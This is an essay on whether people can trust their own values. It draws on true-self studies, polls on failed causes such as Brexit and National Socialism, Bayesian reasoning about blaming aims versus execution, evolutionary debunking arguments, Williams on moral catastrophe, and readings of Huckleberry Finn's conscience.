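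Participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a morally neutral way, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. They said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" shaped by society, or from neither. On average, they chose the true self for 2.72 of four good changes and 2.14 of four bad ones. They also rated how true to themselves the people were being after the change, with averages of 6.81 for good changes and 5.23 for bad ones on a nine-point scale.

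On one common measure, which includes the neutral changes, the effect was about half its original size when participants had to choose between the selves (0.20, down from 0.39) and about two thirds when they used the scale (0.22, down from 0.33). But the direct difference between good and bad changes was at least as large as before. In one clear exception, 59% of participants said that a boss's change for the worse came from the boss's true self, compared with 44% for a change for the better.

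Participants did not all agree about which changes were good. In the other study, they rated how much a change showed a person's true self emerging. Some changes fitted liberal values, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and others fitted conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious.

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
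|---|---|---|
| Liberals (414) | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives (218) | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each group was more inclined to see a true self in changes towards its own values. This effect was much larger than in the original study.

These ratings concern imaginary strangers, so they don't show how people see themselves. But Lee and Feldman also asked participants whether their own true self was good and whether it was bad, on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated the average person's true self as more good than bad, and rated their own even more favorably. Their own true self averaged 82.8 for good and 15.0 for bad, compared with 71.8 and 27.2 for the average person's.

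Someone with this belief might naturally trust any desire that feels deeply their own. Participants in these studies judged other people's desires, not their own, but the results suggest that such trust would be circular. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) discusses an experiment about a man called Jim. In one version, he believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate, and wishes he didn't. In the other, he believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally, and wishes he didn't. Participants tended to say that the first Jim did not value discrimination but that the second did value equality, although each man rejected the feeling.

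Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, concludes that people see a heroin addict's craving as foreign to her true self because they think heroin is bad, not because she wants to be rid of the craving. He also says that when a student is torn between two subjects and neither seems better, most people side with the one she feels drawn to over the one she thinks she should study. If people judge themselves in the same way, they can't find out whether a desire is good by asking "Is this the real me?", because their answer will depend partly on whether they approve of the desire.

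### Condemning one's own desires

However, people don't approve of everything they want. They feel guilty, regret what they have done and resolve to stop wanting certain things. Hughes discusses temptation as being drawn to something one believes is wrong or bad, which would be impossible if people believed all their desires were good. Grzankowski gives the example of someone who agrees that a friend is manipulative and bad for them, but still wants to see the friend. People in this position can feel that their desire makes no sense. The mother at the bath is horrified by her desire even while she has it.

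This is good evidence that people can judge their own desires harshly, and doing so probably does some good. In the survey of pairs who knew each other well, people who were less prone to guilt behaved worse. But people who condemn a desire are usually applying a standard they already accept, as are people who judge their own character. Someone who resolves to stop shouting at his employees because it makes them less productive hasn't asked whether productivity deserves so much of his life. Believing in a good true self may also make such criticism less demanding, since he can decide that the shouting wasn't really him.

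Guilt can also be mistaken. The second Jim is loosely based on Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps a man escape from slavery and believes he is doing wrong. Huck feels so guilty that he writes a letter to turn the man in. He tears it up, but still thinks he will go to hell for doing so.

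## Do people blame the execution and spare the aim?

When something people wanted turns out badly, they can blame the aim or the execution. Blaming the execution lets them keep their values, so one might expect them to do it nearly every time.

The weak version of this hypothesis is that people who hold an aim usually blame the execution when things go wrong. The strong version is that they do so more than they should, given what they knew beforehand and what has happened since. Only the strong version describes a bias, since blaming the execution can be reasonable. If a gardener's first tomatoes die, she probably watered them badly, and she has little reason to conclude that tomatoes aren't worth growing.

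To test the strong version directly, researchers would need to find people who hold an aim, watch it fail, ask them how much the aim and the execution were each to blame, and compare their answers with the evidence. The best-known experiments on blame measure whom people hold responsible for a failure, not whether they think the goal was worth having, so they provide evidence for or against the hypothesis only by analogy. Some opinion polls come closer because pollsters asked supporters of a failed cause what went wrong.

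### What supporters say when a cause fails

In 2023, seven years after Britain voted to leave the European Union, a YouGov poll found that 37% of Leave voters considered Brexit more of a failure than a success. Of these, 75% said it could have succeeded but governments had implemented it badly. Among Remain voters who called Brexit a failure, 77% said it was always going to fail, whatever any government did. The IET's *Less than a fifth of Leave voters believe Brexit has gone well* reports that, in another poll, 70% of Leave supporters who were unhappy with Brexit thought it could have gone well, while 18% thought it could only have gone badly.

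Disappointed Leave voters were readier to blame the leaders who had championed Brexit than Brexit itself. According to YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit 10 years since the referendum* (2026), between 75% and 79% of them held the Conservatives and Boris Johnson responsible, although Johnson had been a leader of the Leave campaign. Nearly half blamed Nigel Farage, who had campaigned to leave for decades.

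But saying that a project was bound to fail is different from saying that its aim was bad. Someone may think national independence is worth having but that leaving the EU was a hopeless way to get it. The 2023 figures also suggest that some people regretted the decision without thinking it was doomed. About 22% of Leave voters said that Britain had been wrong to leave, but no more than about 9% both called Brexit a failure and said it could never have worked. Some of the others may have decided that leaving was a bad choice because only an unusually competent government could have carried it out.

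Leave voters may also have had good reason to separate the aim from the execution. While Britain was still negotiating to leave the EU, the political scientist John Curtice reported in *Concern about the economic consequences of Brexit* that more than 80% of voters thought the government was handling the process badly. This did little to persuade Leave voters that Brexit was a bad idea, but worries about the economic consequences did change some minds. That is a sensible response, because a country's economic prospects are much better evidence of whether it will do well outside the EU than a clumsy negotiation is.

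The aim was much worse in another case. Between 1945 and 1947, the American military government in Germany surveyed people in its zone about National Socialism (the OMGUS surveys). In November 1945, 53% described it as a good idea badly carried out and 41% as a bad idea. The figures were 42% and 48% the following July, but by August 1947 they were 55% and 35%. Among people under 30, who had grown up under the regime, 68% called it a good idea badly carried out. People who excused National Socialism were more likely to blame Hitler's acts on his advisers alone (32%) than on Hitler alone (25%).

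Respondents were answering an occupying army, so they had more reason to hide their sympathy than to exaggerate it. But it isn't clear what they took the "idea" to be. Some may have been thinking of the full employment and national pride they remembered, rather than conquest and murder. A vague description makes the aim easier to excuse, as with Midas's wish.

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, in *When Do People Believe in Socialism?*, analysed responses to a similar statement in a German social survey, that socialism was basically a good idea "that was only badly carried out". Across five surveys between 1991 and 2010, about 73% of people born in East Germany agreed, compared with 43% of those born in the West. Opp had expected agreement to fall in the East as the failures of the old system became more obvious, but it hardly changed. He suggests that the belief does people no harm in daily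 life and is difficult to check, and that many East Germans were disappointed with capitalism too. The statement also combines two claims, so someone who thought socialism was a bad idea badly carried out could only disagree with the whole statement.

The polls are good evidence for the weak version of the hypothesis. They can't establish the strong version, because they don't show how confident people were at the start or how much confidence they should have lost.

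### Protecting oneself and one's party

A related tendency, the self-serving attribution bias, has been studied much more. People with this bias take credit for their successes and blame their failures on other people or circumstances. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 266 studies. On average, people's explanations of good and bad events differed by 0.96 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a large effect. The difference was much smaller in Asian samples (0.30) than in American ones (1.05).

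*Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases* covers 69 studies of real sporting results, with 10,515 athletes. The effect size for the bias was 0.62 when athletes explained their own results and 0.63 when they explained their team's, although journals' preference for publishing positive findings may have inflated both figures. Some of this bias may be reasonable. People who train to win expect their efforts to succeed, so it makes sense for them to ask what got in the way when they lose.

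This bias fits only half of the hypothesis. People protecting their self-image should spare their aims, because those aims are their own. But the execution is often their own too, and then the bias would lead them to blame the weather or the referee instead. It would lead them to blame the execution mainly when somebody else was in charge of it, as politicians were for Leave voters. It could even lead people to blame an aim, if someone else set it. A nurse whose hospital orders her to see twice as many patients may blame complaints on the target rather than on her own work.

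Some evidence on how people judge others suggests that they blame the execution when they know the aim was good. In *The Price of Good Intentions*, Sarin and Cushman told participants that someone had meant well but produced a bad outcome, without saying what the person had done. Participants inferred that the action was bad and the person incompetent, which is a natural conclusion if the intention is known to be good. People mostly assume that their own intentions are good, so they may explain their own failures the same way, but Sarin and Cushman did not test this.

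*When politicians and governments fail, people blame the other party* (Lyons and Jaeger, 2014) tested whether voters blame their own party for failures. Americans read an invented newspaper article about a state government that had failed to balance its budget and had its credit rating cut. Versions of the article varied which party held the governor's office and the legislature, and whether a spokesperson for a credit-rating agency blamed one side. Participants blamed a governor from the other party more when the spokesperson blamed that governor, but they ignored the spokesperson when the governor was from their own party.

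Lyons and Jaeger conclude that people overwhelmingly blame the other party. But when no expert gave an opinion, participants blamed a governor from their own party almost as much as one from the other party. The bias in judging governors came mainly from how people used the expert's evidence. Participants were deciding which politicians to blame for an unbalanced budget, and the article gave them no reason to ask whether budgets should balance.

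*An Outbreak of Selective Attribution* (Graham and Singh, 2023) reports experiments in which Americans read either good or bad news about the Covid-19 pandemic, with no mention of politicians. Democrats and Republicans changed their opinion of how well the country was doing by about the same amount. But in 2020, Republicans held President Trump more responsible for the country's performance after reading good news than after reading bad news, and Democrats did the reverse. When the researchers repeated the experiment in December 2021, under President Biden, Democrats held him more responsible after good news and Republicans held him more responsible after bad news.

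Graham and Singh then compared two explanations for this. People might want to protect their party, or they might believe that one president was competent and the other was not. The second can be reasonable, just as it is reasonable to suspect the car if it breaks down after a good mechanic services it. Beliefs about the president's competence predicted how selectively people assigned responsibility, while attachment to a party predicted very little once the researchers controlled for these beliefs. Telling participants that they would have to justify their answers, which usually makes people reason more carefully, made no difference. Party loyalty may still have helped to shape the beliefs about competence. The polls about Brexit and socialism are ambiguous in the same way, because people who spare an aim may be protecting it or may just be drawing conclusions from their high opinion of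 it.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The management scholar Chris Argyris thought organisations are much better at correcting their methods than at questioning their aims. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, Argyris (1982) explains the difference with a thermostat set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, which turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. He calls this single-loop learning, which means correcting errors without changing the underlying goals and policies. In double-loop learning, people also question the goals and policies, for example by asking whether 68 degrees is the right setting.

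Argyris says that nearly all learning in organisations is single-loop, partly because it is safer. A manager can report that a department has missed its budget without upsetting anyone much, if there is an easy remedy. It is harder to report that the budget serves the wrong objective, or that a colleague is incompetent. Argyris also thinks people often follow different rules from the ones they profess. Almost everyone he studied acted as if the point was to win and stay in control, and people who act this way rarely let others challenge their assumptions.

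Argyris's main example in the article is a large newspaper whose senior managers treated their dealings with one another as contests. Most of them believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. Argyris doubted this but helped them get technical advice. A year later, some errors had disappeared, but the managers were as competitive as before, and the new financial system hid the more difficult problems. The managers who had most strongly opposed discussing their rivalry admitted that the system had made the rivalry harder to deal with.

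The distinction is useful, but the newspaper case is weak evidence for how common single-loop learning is. Argyris was an adviser to the newspaper, had predicted the failure, and had no similar newspaper for comparison. He reports that every organisation he and a colleague had studied fitted their model, which might mean that the model is right or that it is too flexible for any case to contradict it. The managers avoided discussing how they treated one another, but the case doesn't show whether they were equally unwilling to question the newspaper's purpose. A high proportion of single-loop learning could also be healthy, because a company that reconsidered its purpose after every small error would get little done.

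Researchers who evaluate public programmes similarly distinguish implementation failure from theory failure. Suppose a city pays for free school breakfasts to raise exam results, and the results do not improve. If the breakfasts often failed to arrive, the implementation failed. If the children ate them every day and learned no more than before, the theory that breakfast improves results was wrong, at least in that city. Evaluators can tell these apart by recording how many breakfasts the schools served, as well as the exam results. Without such records, supporters can always blame poor implementation.

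A theory failure is still different from an aim failure. The theory is that breakfasts raise exam results, and the aim is to raise them. Schools might raise results by dropping music and sport and making anxious children practise exam papers. The evaluators would report that the programme had worked, but their data would not show whether higher results were worth these changes. The Remain voters who said that Brexit was always going to fail may also have been describing a theory failure, if they meant that leaving the EU could not bring the prosperity and control its supporters wanted.

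### How much to blame the aim

Probability theory gives a way to separate bias from good sense. Suppose some friends want to live in a commune and are 95% confident that the aim is sound, meaning that communal life would be good for them. They think each attempt has a 60% chance of being well run. An attempt succeeds only if the aim is sound and the friends run it well. Each time one fails, they start again with a new house and new rules.

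If the aim is sound, an attempt fails 40% of the time. If the aim is bad, every attempt fails. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the aim is bad after n failures and no successes:

P(bad aim) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4ⁿ)

For one failure, this is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.38), or about 12%. The same assumptions give the chance that the friends ran the latest attempt badly.

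| Failures so far | Chance that the aim is bad | Chance that the latest attempt was badly run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 93% |
| 2 | 25% | 85% |
| 3 | 45% | 73% |
| 4 | 67% | 60% |

The two chances add up to more than 100% because a badly run attempt can also have a bad aim. The friends would be right to blame the way they ran the commune after one failure, but after four, the aim is more likely to be at fault. So blaming the execution is not a bias in itself, but the friends would be biased if four failures left them as confident in communal life as they were at the start.

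The result depends on several assumptions:

- The attempts are independent of one another. If the same quarrelsome treasurer ruins all four, the failures have a common cause and say much less about the aim. In the extreme case, where one bad execution guarantees that the rest will be bad too, four failures count as one, and the chance of a bad aim stays at 12%.
- The quality of the execution is independent of the aim. If people tend to run a commune badly because communal life doesn't suit them, then bad management is itself evidence against the aim.
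- A sound aim and a good execution always lead to success, so the calculation treats bad luck as a form of bad execution.

The 60% figure matters as much as any of these. If the friends expected only 10% of attempts to be well run, four failures would raise the chance of a bad aim from 5% to just 7%. People can therefore easily protect an aim by deciding after each failure that good execution is rarer than they had thought. They may sometimes be right. But if the friends had expected only 10% from the start, they would have given their first commune less than a 10% chance of success, and they probably would not have sold their flats.

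The same arithmetic shows why the Brexit polls are hard to interpret. Suppose a Leave voter began with the friends' figures, and a Remain voter began with a 70% chance that leaving was a bad aim. After one failed execution, the Leave voter should put the chance of a bad aim at 12%, and the Remain voter at 85%. The first would blame the execution and the second the aim, and both would have reasoned correctly from their starting estimates. But at least one of those estimates must have been poor, and it may have been biased, because people who think a policy is right also tend to expect it to work.

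A better sign of bias would be a failure to change one's mind. By 2023, the share of Leave voters who thought the decision was right had fallen to 65%, the lowest YouGov had recorded, and in 2026 it was 64%. So some people did lose confidence, but the polls can't show whether they lost as much as they should have. It is also debatable whether Brexit has been carried out once or repeatedly, since successive prime ministers worked on it but inherited one another's agreements. Socialism has been tried many more times, but several governments copied the Soviet Union, so their failures are not fully independent either.

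### A bad aim that succeeds

Repeated failure can expose a bad aim in the commune example only because the example assumes that a bad aim always leads to failure. But people often judge success by whether they got what they were trying to get, and by that standard, pursuing a bad aim well counts as success. An attempt then has the same 40% chance of failing whether the aim is sound or bad, so failures are not evidence about the aim. However many times the friends failed, the chance that communal life was bad for them would still be 5%.

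Success is even more misleading. Under the original assumptions, bad aims never succeed, so one success proves that an aim is good. Someone who reasons this way but counts achieving any aim as a success will become certain that a terrible aim is good the first time they achieve it. A landlord who succeeds in keeping black tenants out of his building has no failure to explain, and if he reviews his methods, he will find that they work.

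Single-loop learning cannot help him, because it starts from an error, and by his own standard he has made none. Similarly, a thermostat set to 50 degrees in a newborn nursery may keep the room at exactly that temperature. Double-loop learning could reveal that the goal is wrong in either case, but in Argyris's account people usually turn to it when things are going wrong.

Many of the Germans who called National Socialism a good idea badly carried out were living in ruined cities after a lost war. Even someone who shared all of the regime's aims could fault it for the defeat, for example by blaming the generals. If Germany had won, that person would have had much less to complain about, though the regime's aims would have been just as bad.

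## Do the origins and history of our values give reason to distrust them?

Someone who achieves a bad aim won't learn from the result that it was bad, but might start to doubt it after learning where it came from. A man who discovers that he admires his country's army only because he grew up on its propaganda has a reason to reconsider, even though propaganda is sometimes true. Some philosophers extend this doubt to human values in general, because natural selection shaped them regardless of whether they were good. Another argument is that most past societies sincerely approved of terrible things, so ours probably does too.

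### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The best-known evolutionary argument comes from Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). It targets realism about value in general, not only about morality.

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence has nothing to do with the independent truth about value, or that the two are related.
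3. If they are unrelated, it would take an extraordinary coincidence for most of our values to be correct.
4. If they are related, selection must have favoured ancestors who could detect truths about value. But biology has a better explanation of why our ancestors valued what they did.
5. Realists are therefore left with either widespread error or bad science.

For the first step, Street points to values that people hold almost everywhere, such as putting one's own children before strangers and returning favours. Almost nobody thinks that a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks selection acted on tendencies simpler than whole moral opinions, like the pull a bird feels to feed its chicks, and that these tendencies influenced the opinions people later formed. She expects that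 if we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't theirs, our considered views about killing children would be different.

Street calls this picture speculative, and it fits some values better than others. Selection easily explains why parents love their children, but not why monks take vows of celibacy. She accepts that culture and reasoning also shape our values, but she thinks a similar dilemma would arise for any major influence on them that we can explain without mentioning whether those values are true.

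Street illustrates the third step by imagining someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. They might land there, but only by luck. An obvious reply is that sailors have compasses, and people can likewise correct their values by reasoning about them. Street answers that such reasoning always tests some values against others, so it can't guide people if nearly all the values they start with are wrong.

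The fourth step compares two explanations of parental concern, for example. One is that our ancestors benefited from recognizing that they truly ought to look after their children. The other, which is Street's, is that people who thought they ought to look after their children did so, and more of the children survived. Street's explanation works whether or not the thought was true. Beliefs about predators are different, because believing that a leopard is near helps only if the belief is often true. Street's explanation also covers tendencies that many people now reject and would not say evolved because they were correct, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group.

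Some realists defend the idea that evolution shaped us to recognize truths about value. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this idea fail. The idea is more plausible if facts about value are ordinary natural facts, such as facts about what makes a group flourish, since animals can evolve to notice those. Street replies that the problem remains, because we would still need to have evolved the right view about which natural facts are facts about value.

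Pain looks like a better case for the realist, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street replies that this depends on what the realist means by pain. If pain is only a sensation, a drug might make a patient enjoy it, and then it is hard to see what would be bad about it. If disliking the sensation is part of what makes it pain, its badness depends on an attitude. A realist could accept this and still hold that, whatever anyone thinks, it is bad for a creature to feel something it cannot stand. But evolved creatures would be likely to believe that principle too.

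### Third-factor replies and Street's alternative

Several realists explain the match between our values and the truth through a third factor connected to both, just as two clocks can agree without affecting each other because someone set them both. For example, Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, assumes that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. Selection gave people values that tend to promote survival. If survival is good, many of those values will be roughly correct, even though our ancestors never detected any truths about value.

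Erik Wielenberg's third factor is a set of evolved mental abilities, such as reason. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains that, in his view, having these abilities guarantees that a creature has rights, if rights exist. The same abilities lead the creature to believe that it has rights, so the belief and the fact are correlated.

*Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* explains that replies of this type assume a particular moral claim, such as that survival is good, and use it to show that moral beliefs are largely reliable. Critics object that this assumes what is in question. We would believe that survival is good even if it were not, because ancestors who thought otherwise left few descendants. Realists can answer that every defence of a basic human ability is circular, since nobody can show that eyesight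 is reliable without relying on something they have seen.

This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because an eye test can reveal poor eyesight, and it is hard to see how the third-factor argument could reveal bad values. Intelligent creatures who evolved like lions might approve of killing their stepchildren. They could also start from the premise that reproductive success is somewhat good, notice that their values promote it, and conclude that those values are roughly correct. Enoch could say that other goods outweigh reproductive success in their case, but to know that, we would have to trust our own values over theirs. So third-factor replies usefully show that realism is compatible with our values being mostly right, but they give no independent evidence that our values are right.

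Street avoids this problem by rejecting realism. On the constructivist view she describes, what a person has reason to do depends on which of their judgements would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state reached by adjusting particular judgements and general principles until they agree. The match between values and truth is then no coincidence, because natural selection supplied many of the attitudes that determine the truth. People can still be wrong on this view. For example, someone who thinks it is fine to treat outsiders worse is mistaken if that judgement would not survive comparison with the rest of what they value. A drawback is that the lion-like creatures might be right to kill their stepchildren if their values were consistent.

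So the dilemma by itself gives people a reason to distrust either their values or realism, but not their values in particular. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, criticises philosophers who use evolution to discredit only the moral views they dislike. Such arguments presuppose that there are objective truths about value, and if they work at all, they would force us to revise our values far more radically than these philosophers intend. For instance, if someone dismisses loyalty to family as merely a product of evolution, the same argument could be made against sympathy.

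### The chance of an unrecognised catastrophe

The historical argument does not depend on a theory of how values evolved. Williams (2015), writing for moral realists, argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that liberal Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He uses the term to mean wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and widely shared, as slavery was.

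Williams's first argument is inductive. He challenges readers to name one other society that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, exploit foreigners or routinely torture prisoners. Many of the people responsible seem to have been proud of what they did. The Romans, who kept slaves and crucified people, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. Williams doubts that our generation is the first to get everything right. He thinks the first generation to do so will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

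Williams says that he is not a historian and that this is largely his impression. The claim about past societies is hard to dispute, but their mistakes may not have been as invisible as he suggests. Enslaved people could easily see what was wrong with slavery. Mark Twain, who grew up in the slave state of Missouri, recalled that nobody there spoke against it in his hearing, and that if the slaves objected "they were wise and said nothing". So some historical blind spots were those of people with power, and a society that listened to its victims might have fewer of them, though listening would help less with victims who cannot speak, such as farm animals.

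Williams's second argument is that a society can go wrong in so many ways that it is unlikely to avoid them all. Americans kill about a hundred million pigs a year. If a pig is even a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, this is as bad as killing a million people a year. If abortion is murder, the United States has tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If abortion is harmless, many women with accidental pregnancies have given up careers and plans because their culture wrongly taught them that they should. Williams has similar worries about prisons, global poverty and future generations.

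Suppose a society faces 20 independent moral questions and has a 95% chance of answering each one correctly. Its chance of answering them all correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So it is probably wrong about something, even though it is right to be confident in each answer.

But moral questions are rarely independent. A society that wrongly thinks animal suffering doesn't matter will probably make mistakes about farming, hunting and laboratory experiments together. A perfect record is more likely when errors cluster like this, and less likely when they exclude each other, since a society cannot, for instance, punish a crime both too harshly and too leniently. Williams mentions mutually exclusive errors, but they make little difference when they come in pairs.

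| How 20 possible errors, each with a 5% chance, are related | Chance of no error |
|---|---|
| All independent | 36% |
| Ten independent pairs, in which only one of the two errors can occur | 35% |
| Four independent groups of five, each entirely right or entirely wrong | 81% |
| All 20 right or wrong together | 95% |

The result also depends on the 95% figure. If the society had a 99% chance of answering each question correctly, its chance of a perfect record on 20 independent questions would be 82%.

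Most errors are also not catastrophic. If one in ten is, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10% among the 20 independent questions and 39% among 100. Williams avoids this problem by applying his 95% to the claim that a practice is not catastrophic. For 15 independent claims of that kind, he gets a 46% chance that all are true. He considers these figures conservative because he thinks the full list is longer and some of the risks are greater than 5%. The calculation shows how small doubts add up, but nobody has a record of past answers from which to estimate how large those doubts should be.

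People with good values can also cause a catastrophe through factual mistakes. Williams deliberately includes such mistakes, for example misjudging what religious teaching does to children. Similarly, a country that imprisons too many people because it overestimates how much crime this prevents may have a good aim. The chance that our values are badly wrong is therefore lower than the chance that we are doing something terrible. It may still be high enough to worry about, because slavery and religious persecution depended partly on views about whose suffering mattered.

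### Judging the past by present standards

Using history as evidence of moral error assumes that our standards are better than our ancestors'. But history would seem to show steady moral progress even if moral opinion had only drifted without improving. People would judge the past by their own standards, so they would find their grandparents' opinions worse than their parents', which would be closer to their own.

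Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, accepts that he can judge moralities only by his own standards. He uses "bad morality" to mean only a morality whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and he doesn't claim he can prove that his own principles are better. He can't coherently call his own morality bad, but he is sure it could change in ways he would later be glad of. But being glad of a change afterwards doesn't show that it was for the better, and the same is true of the decision to have a child.

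A better defence is that some changes are improvements even by standards that people held before the change. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, describes how white people in Missouri in the 1830s and 1840s, when slavery was legal there, disagreed about whether an owner could rightly split up a family by selling slaves. Many also saw something wrong with selling slaves "down the river" to the plantations of the Deep South, where the work was harsher. These people already thought that slaves' family ties and suffering mattered at least somewhat. Twain remembered that when he was ten, he saw a man kill a slave for some clumsiness. He knew that the owner had a right to do it, yet it seemed "somehow wrong", and nobody in the village approved.

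An abolitionist could therefore appeal to standards that slaveholders accepted and ask why they applied them so narrowly. This is much less circular than condemning slaveholders by a principle they had never heard of. Some circularity remains, because slaveholders also believed in property rights and could have satisfied their scruples by keeping slave families together. To say that family ties should have outweighed property rights, we have to decide which of their standards mattered more. But random drift of opinion would not explain why people who practised slavery already accepted parts of the case against it.

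### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Twain set *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* in that society. Huck, a boy of 13 or 14, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they near a free state, Jim talks happily about buying his wife and children out of slavery, or having someone steal them if their owner refuses. Huck is appalled. He thinks he has wronged Jim's owner, who never harmed him, and he sets off in a canoe to report Jim. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether his companion is black or white, he tries to tell them the truth but can't. He says the man is white, and despises himself for being weak.

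Bennett sees this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. All of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in, and he has only a feeling against it. Huck values respect for property, including property in people, whereas his wish to protect Jim is a desire that he condemns. If he had acted on his values, he would have done something much worse. So people who resist every impulse they disapprove of do not necessarily act better than people who give in.

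Bennett thinks people should use their sympathies to test their principles, as the poet Wilfred Owen did when the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into a virtual pacifist. Huck never does this. He decides he is too badly brought up to be good, and gives up on morality without asking whether slavery might be wrong. Bennett doesn't think people should always follow their sympathies, though. A mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should still let the doctor come near.

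Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck deserves more credit than this. A boy who was merely soft-hearted would have done right by accident. On her reading, after weeks of talking and living with Jim, Huck has come to see him as a person like himself, without ever putting this into words. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which his society would consider unthinkable. This perception makes him reluctant to betray Jim, so he acts for a good moral reason without recognising it as one. She calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge" and compares him to a student who preaches selfishness with *Atlas Shrugged* in hand, then loses sleep helping his classmates.

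If Arpaly is right, an impulse that someone condemns may contain information that their principles leave out. But Clarke points out that Huck's feelings are not very reliable either. Huck feels sorry for the stranger who owns Jim's children, and not for the children. After Jim is captured near the end of the book, Huck joins his friend Tom Sawyer in an elaborate game of rescuing him. They fill Jim's cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food. It damages Jim's teeth, and Huck is delighted with how well it works. Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathies can't be trusted to correct his bad principles, because those principles have shaped them, and that he needed to think consciously about slavery.

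Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts that Huck ever concludes that he is doing wrong. When Twain performed the scene on tour, he added a line in which Huck can't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton takes this to show that Huck's feeling for Jim already seems moral to him, and that he is torn between two moral claims. Twain described the scene as a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". On this reading, Huck is less an example of someone acting against a value he holds than of someone confused by having a bad one.

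Huck is also fictional, so he shows that endorsed values can be worse than unendorsed feelings, not that they usually are. For the opposite outcome, Bennett uses a real person, Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps and spoke of mass murder as a painful duty. Bennett believes that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it, but Holton disputes this. In the same speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler said that decency was owed only to people "of our own blood", and the stomach pains that Bennett blames on inner conflict began long before the killing did. Himmler therefore seems to have had a terrible value and no feeling that opposed it. This possibility is more worrying than Huck's case because nothing in Himmler's own mind would have prompted him to reconsider.

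A conflict between a feeling and a principle is most informative when the two have different sources. Huck learned his principles from a slave-owning town, and learned to care about Jim by living with him. When his principles and his sympathy conflict, at least one is probably wrong. Evolution may have shaped his capacity for sympathy, as Street would say, but that doesn't make his sympathy less reliable than the principles he learned from the town.

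### Disagreement among careful people

Disagreements between people raise the same issue. Thoughtful, well-informed people have disagreed for generations about abortion, eating animals and how much the rich owe the poor. Williams remarks that moral theory has reached no consensus "even among experts". If moral realism is true and two people give opposite answers to the same question, at least one is wrong, however careful they were.

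When careful people disagree on a question, the size of the split limits how reliable they can be on it as a group. If 60% of them say yes and 40% say no, at most 60% are right. Someone who is 95% sure of either answer is therefore claiming to be much more reliable than the average careful person. They may be, but they need a reason to think so other than their own certainty, because people on the other side are often just as certain.

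This changes the earlier calculation. Suppose careful people split 60 to 40 on five of the 20 questions, and a society has a 60% chance of being right on each of those and a 95% chance on each of the others. If the questions are independent, its chance of getting all 20 right falls from 36% to about 4%. Its members would most need to doubt themselves on the five disputed questions, whereas the earlier calculation spread the doubt evenly across all 20.

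Some disagreements give us less reason to distrust our values than they seem to. Two people who argue about the death penalty may share the same values and disagree about whether it deters murder. Others may be weighing goods, such as liberty and equality, that can't be compared exactly. A constructivist like Street can also say that two people with different attitudes sometimes have different reasons, so that neither is mistaken. Disagreements that none of this explains are harder to dismiss. For example, people who agree that a pig feels pain and that pain is bad still disagree about whether it is wrong to kill the pig for food.

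Agreement is also weak evidence that our values are good. Nearly everyone thinks that parents should favour their own children, but natural selection would have led people to think so whether or not it was true. White Missourians mostly agreed about slavery because they had heard the same sermons. Agreement is better evidence when people reach it from different starting points, especially when the conclusion goes against the interests of some of them, as when a slaveholder comes to agree with the people he owns that slavery is wrong.

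## Can reflective equilibrium correct bad values?

Many white Missourians accepted slavery but thought it wrong to split up an enslaved family. People whose moral opinions conflict in this way can use reflective equilibrium, a method of comparing their judgements with general principles and revising both until the two agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers who test a principle against examples are usually using some version of it. Its successes and failures are therefore good evidence of how far people can correct their values by thinking carefully.

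### How the method works

Nelson Goodman applied the idea to logic in the 1950s. John Rawls named it and applied it to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls's version has four steps.

1. Collect your considered judgements, which are moral judgements you made calmly, with adequate information and without an obvious source of distortion. Rawls leaves out judgements that people make when they are frightened or stand to gain from the answer, and judgements in which they have little confidence.
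2. Look for general principles that would explain these judgements.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgement, revise whichever seems less credible.
4. Repeat until the principles and judgements agree.

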